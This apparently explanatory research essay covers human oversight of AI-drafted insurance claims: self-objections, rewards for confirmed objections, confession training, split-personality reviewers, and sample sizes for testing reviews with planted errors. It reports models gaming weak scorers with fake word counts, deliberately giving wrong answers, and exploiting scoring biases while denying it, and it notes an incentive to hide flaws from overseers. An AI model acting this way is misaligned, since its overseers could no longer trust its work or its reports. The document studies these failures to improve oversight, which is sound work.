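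In the claims office, the overseer could investigate the empty house and then check one condition drawn at random from the company's list. If one of the ten conditions is broken, and the overseer performs 90% of checks correctly, the random check finds the broken condition only 9% of the time. This gives little protection on a single claim, but over thousands of claims it would show the company how often drafts fail on points that the system never raises.

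Zhang and colleagues have not tested their proposal on people, but they ran simulations in which Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, without fixed checks or a fixed threshold. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Haiku accepted 15% of wrong first answers and 67% of correct ones unchanged. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 32% of the wrong ones and 25% of the correct ones. On those questions, an answer that survived questioning was therefore no more likely to be right, perhaps because Haiku could not judge the replies. An overseer may also have trouble judging a system's replies to objections about an unfamiliar subject.

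### Rewards for objections that prove correct

Developers could also train AI systems to raise better objections. Rewarding a system for including any objection encourages minor ones with neat replies, so the reward should depend on whether an outside check confirms the objection. A person could check it against the policy, or a test could run the program. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to think this is practical: verifying one fault that a model points out is easier than finding every fault in its answer. If the objection is that page nine requires a relative, an overseer can confirm it in a minute.

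A flat reward for each confirmed objection would still favour trivial ones. Suppose a checker confirms a misspelt street name 99% of the time but the point about page nine only 60% of the time, because checking that point takes more understanding. With a reward of 1 for any confirmed objection, the misspelling averages 0.99 and the point about page nine averages 0.6. If the reward reflects the money at stake, say 1 for the misspelling and 100 for the point about page nine, the averages become 0.99 and 60. Developers would also need to penalise a system for leaving out a serious flaw it has detected. Otherwise, it could omit a flaw whenever mentioning it might get its draft rejected.

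A system has a considerable incentive to withhold objections to its own drafts. Suppose it earns a reward of 1 for an approved draft, and overseers approve 40% of its wrong drafts. If it doesn't mention the flaw in a wrong draft, it earns 0.4 on average. If it points out the flaw, the overseer rejects the draft, and the system earns only the reward for the objection. Unless that reward is more than 0.4, training favours silence. To fix this, developers could raise the reward for objections or score them separately from the answer.

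### Reporting doubts through a separate channel

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method of the second kind. Researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a report after its answer. The report lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgments. Another model scores the report only for honesty, and that score does not affect the reward for the answer, so the model can admit a fault without lowering that reward.

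In one experiment, Barak and colleagues deliberately used a weak model to score both the answers and the confessions. The task was to write sentences of exact lengths, and the model learned to put "(12)" after a sentence whether or not it had 12 words. As training went on, the scorer became worse at detecting rule violations in the answers, but the confessions became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted to nearly all of its violations. Barak and colleagues explain that once a model has cheated, showing how it cheated is usually easier than inventing a lie that convinces the scorer.

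OpenAI reports an average probability of 4.4%, across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, that the model broke its instructions and then did not confess. That appears to be a share of all cases rather than of violations alone. If the model broke its instructions in half of all cases, it would have failed to confess to 8.8% of its violations. In later results, training made confessions more explicit on most tests, but not on one where the model deliberately gave wrong answers to avoid scoring too well. There it often admitted that its answers were wrong without saying why it had given them.

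Confessions would help less with honest mistakes. OpenAI found that nearly all missed violations involved unclear instructions or an error the model had not detected. A system that misread page nine would not have detected its error either. Barak and colleagues add that a model might answer the questions in the report honestly without revealing problems that nobody thought to ask about.

In the reports, the model also defends its answer to some extent, by explaining how it met each instruction it believes it followed. An overseer who sees nine explained successes and one failure might find the report reassuring overall. The company could show only the failures and uncertainties, but OpenAI has not tested whether either version of the report helps people catch errors.

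Asking an untrained model about its weaknesses is less promising. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that models were poor at predicting their own behaviour from a description of a situation, and that they understated how harmful it would be. Predicting behaviour is a different task from criticising a finished draft, but a bias towards denying faults would be a problem in both.

Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, separate the reviewer from the writer more completely. They train a small set of additional weights that stay off while the model writes its answer. Switching them on afterwards turns the model into a reviewer that can use the model's internal processing of the answer. The writer never sees the review, and training the reviewer cannot change how the writer behaves.

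The researchers tried this on a version of Llama 3.3 that others had trained to exploit made-up scoring biases and deny doing so.

| Reviewer | Exploitative answers flagged | Clean answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, without the additional weights | 0% | 100% |
| An ordinary Llama 3.3 | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The same model, with the additional weights | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The comparison with ordinary Llama suggests that the reviewer used information an outsider lacked. However, Dietz and colleagues reported results for the best of several review prompts and trained each version only once. Half of the test answers were exploitative. If only 2% were, about 70% of the flags would be false alarms at the same error rates, and staff might stop taking them seriously. This model also had information about the biases it was exploiting, whereas a system that has misread a policy has no hidden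 information about its mistake to reveal.

### Testing the process with planted errors

An organisation can test its own review by mixing drafts with known errors into the ordinary ones. The best errors to plant are ones the system has made before, because an argument that misled the system may also mislead a reader. The rest of each draft should be consistent with its error, as in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, or the inconsistency will reveal the error. The share of wrong drafts should be close to the normal rate so that staff don't become unusually suspicious. The organisation should tell staff that some drafts are tests, and it must stop any planted claim before payment.

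Each overseer would read one of four versions:

| Version | What the draft contains about the empty house |
|---|---|
| No objection | Nothing |
| Unrebutted self-objection | The 30-day exclusion and the homeowner's departure |
| Rebutted self-objection | The same objection, followed by the reply about the neighbour |
| Independent critic | An objection from a separate system, with no reply |

If the critic's objection has the same wording as the unrebutted one, any difference in results between those two versions must come from who appears to have raised it. But a critic's main advantage is that it may find better objections, so a company deciding whether to use a critic should let it write its own. Some of the planted errors should concern the point the objection raises, and others should be elsewhere in the draft.

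The first of the test's three main measures is the missed-error rate. Overseers should also write down why they rejected a draft, because someone who turns down the claim over the plumber's date has not found the error on page nine. The company also needs their decisions on correct drafts, to tell whether overseers are better at spotting errors or are just rejecting more drafts. The second measure is how much overseers check, which the company can record as the pages they open, the calls they make and the time they spend.

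The third is revision. About a week after the decision, a colleague raises a new counterargument that the draft never mentioned, sound in some cases and unsound in others. Only approved claims can be reopened, and the four versions may lead to different approvals, so the company should also compare final decisions on all drafts. Otherwise, a version that persuaded only the least doubtful overseers could appear to make people stubborn.

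### How many people the test needs

Suppose that overseers miss 40% of errors in drafts without objections, and that the company wants to know if rebutted self-objections raise this to 50%. For an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the 5% significance level, the number of judgments of wrong drafts it needs for each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 − 0.4)² = 384

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. This formula treats every judgment as independent, but one person's judgments tend to be alike. The intraclass correlation measures how alike they are. If it is 0.1 and each person judges eight wrong drafts, the company has to multiply the number of judgments by

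1 + (8 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.7

That makes about 653 judgments, or 82 people, for each version, and 328 people for all four. If a fifth of the drafts are wrong, each person has to review 40 drafts to see eight wrong ones, for a total of 13,120 reviews. At five minutes each, the reviews would take nearly 1,100 hours.

This is the minimum for a single comparison. A company that compares all three kinds of objection with the one-sided draft has three chances of a false alarm. Correcting for this by dividing the 5% significance level by three raises the requirement to about 110 people per version. Examining errors inside and outside the objection separately would leave only four wrong drafts of each kind per person. With 82 people per version, the company could then reliably detect a rise of about 12 percentage points for each kind, but not one of 10.

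Few claims departments are that large. With 20 overseers split between two versions, and eight wrong drafts each, the company could reliably detect only a rise of nearly 30 percentage points in the share of errors missed. Giving the same people more drafts helps only up to a point, because if one person's judgments have a correlation of 0.1, even hundreds of them are worth no more than ten independent ones. Companies that use the same drafting system could run the test together. A small company that tests alone and finds no significant difference should not conclude that rebutted self-objections are safe, because the test could fail to detect a rise from 40% to 50% in the share of errors its overseers miss.
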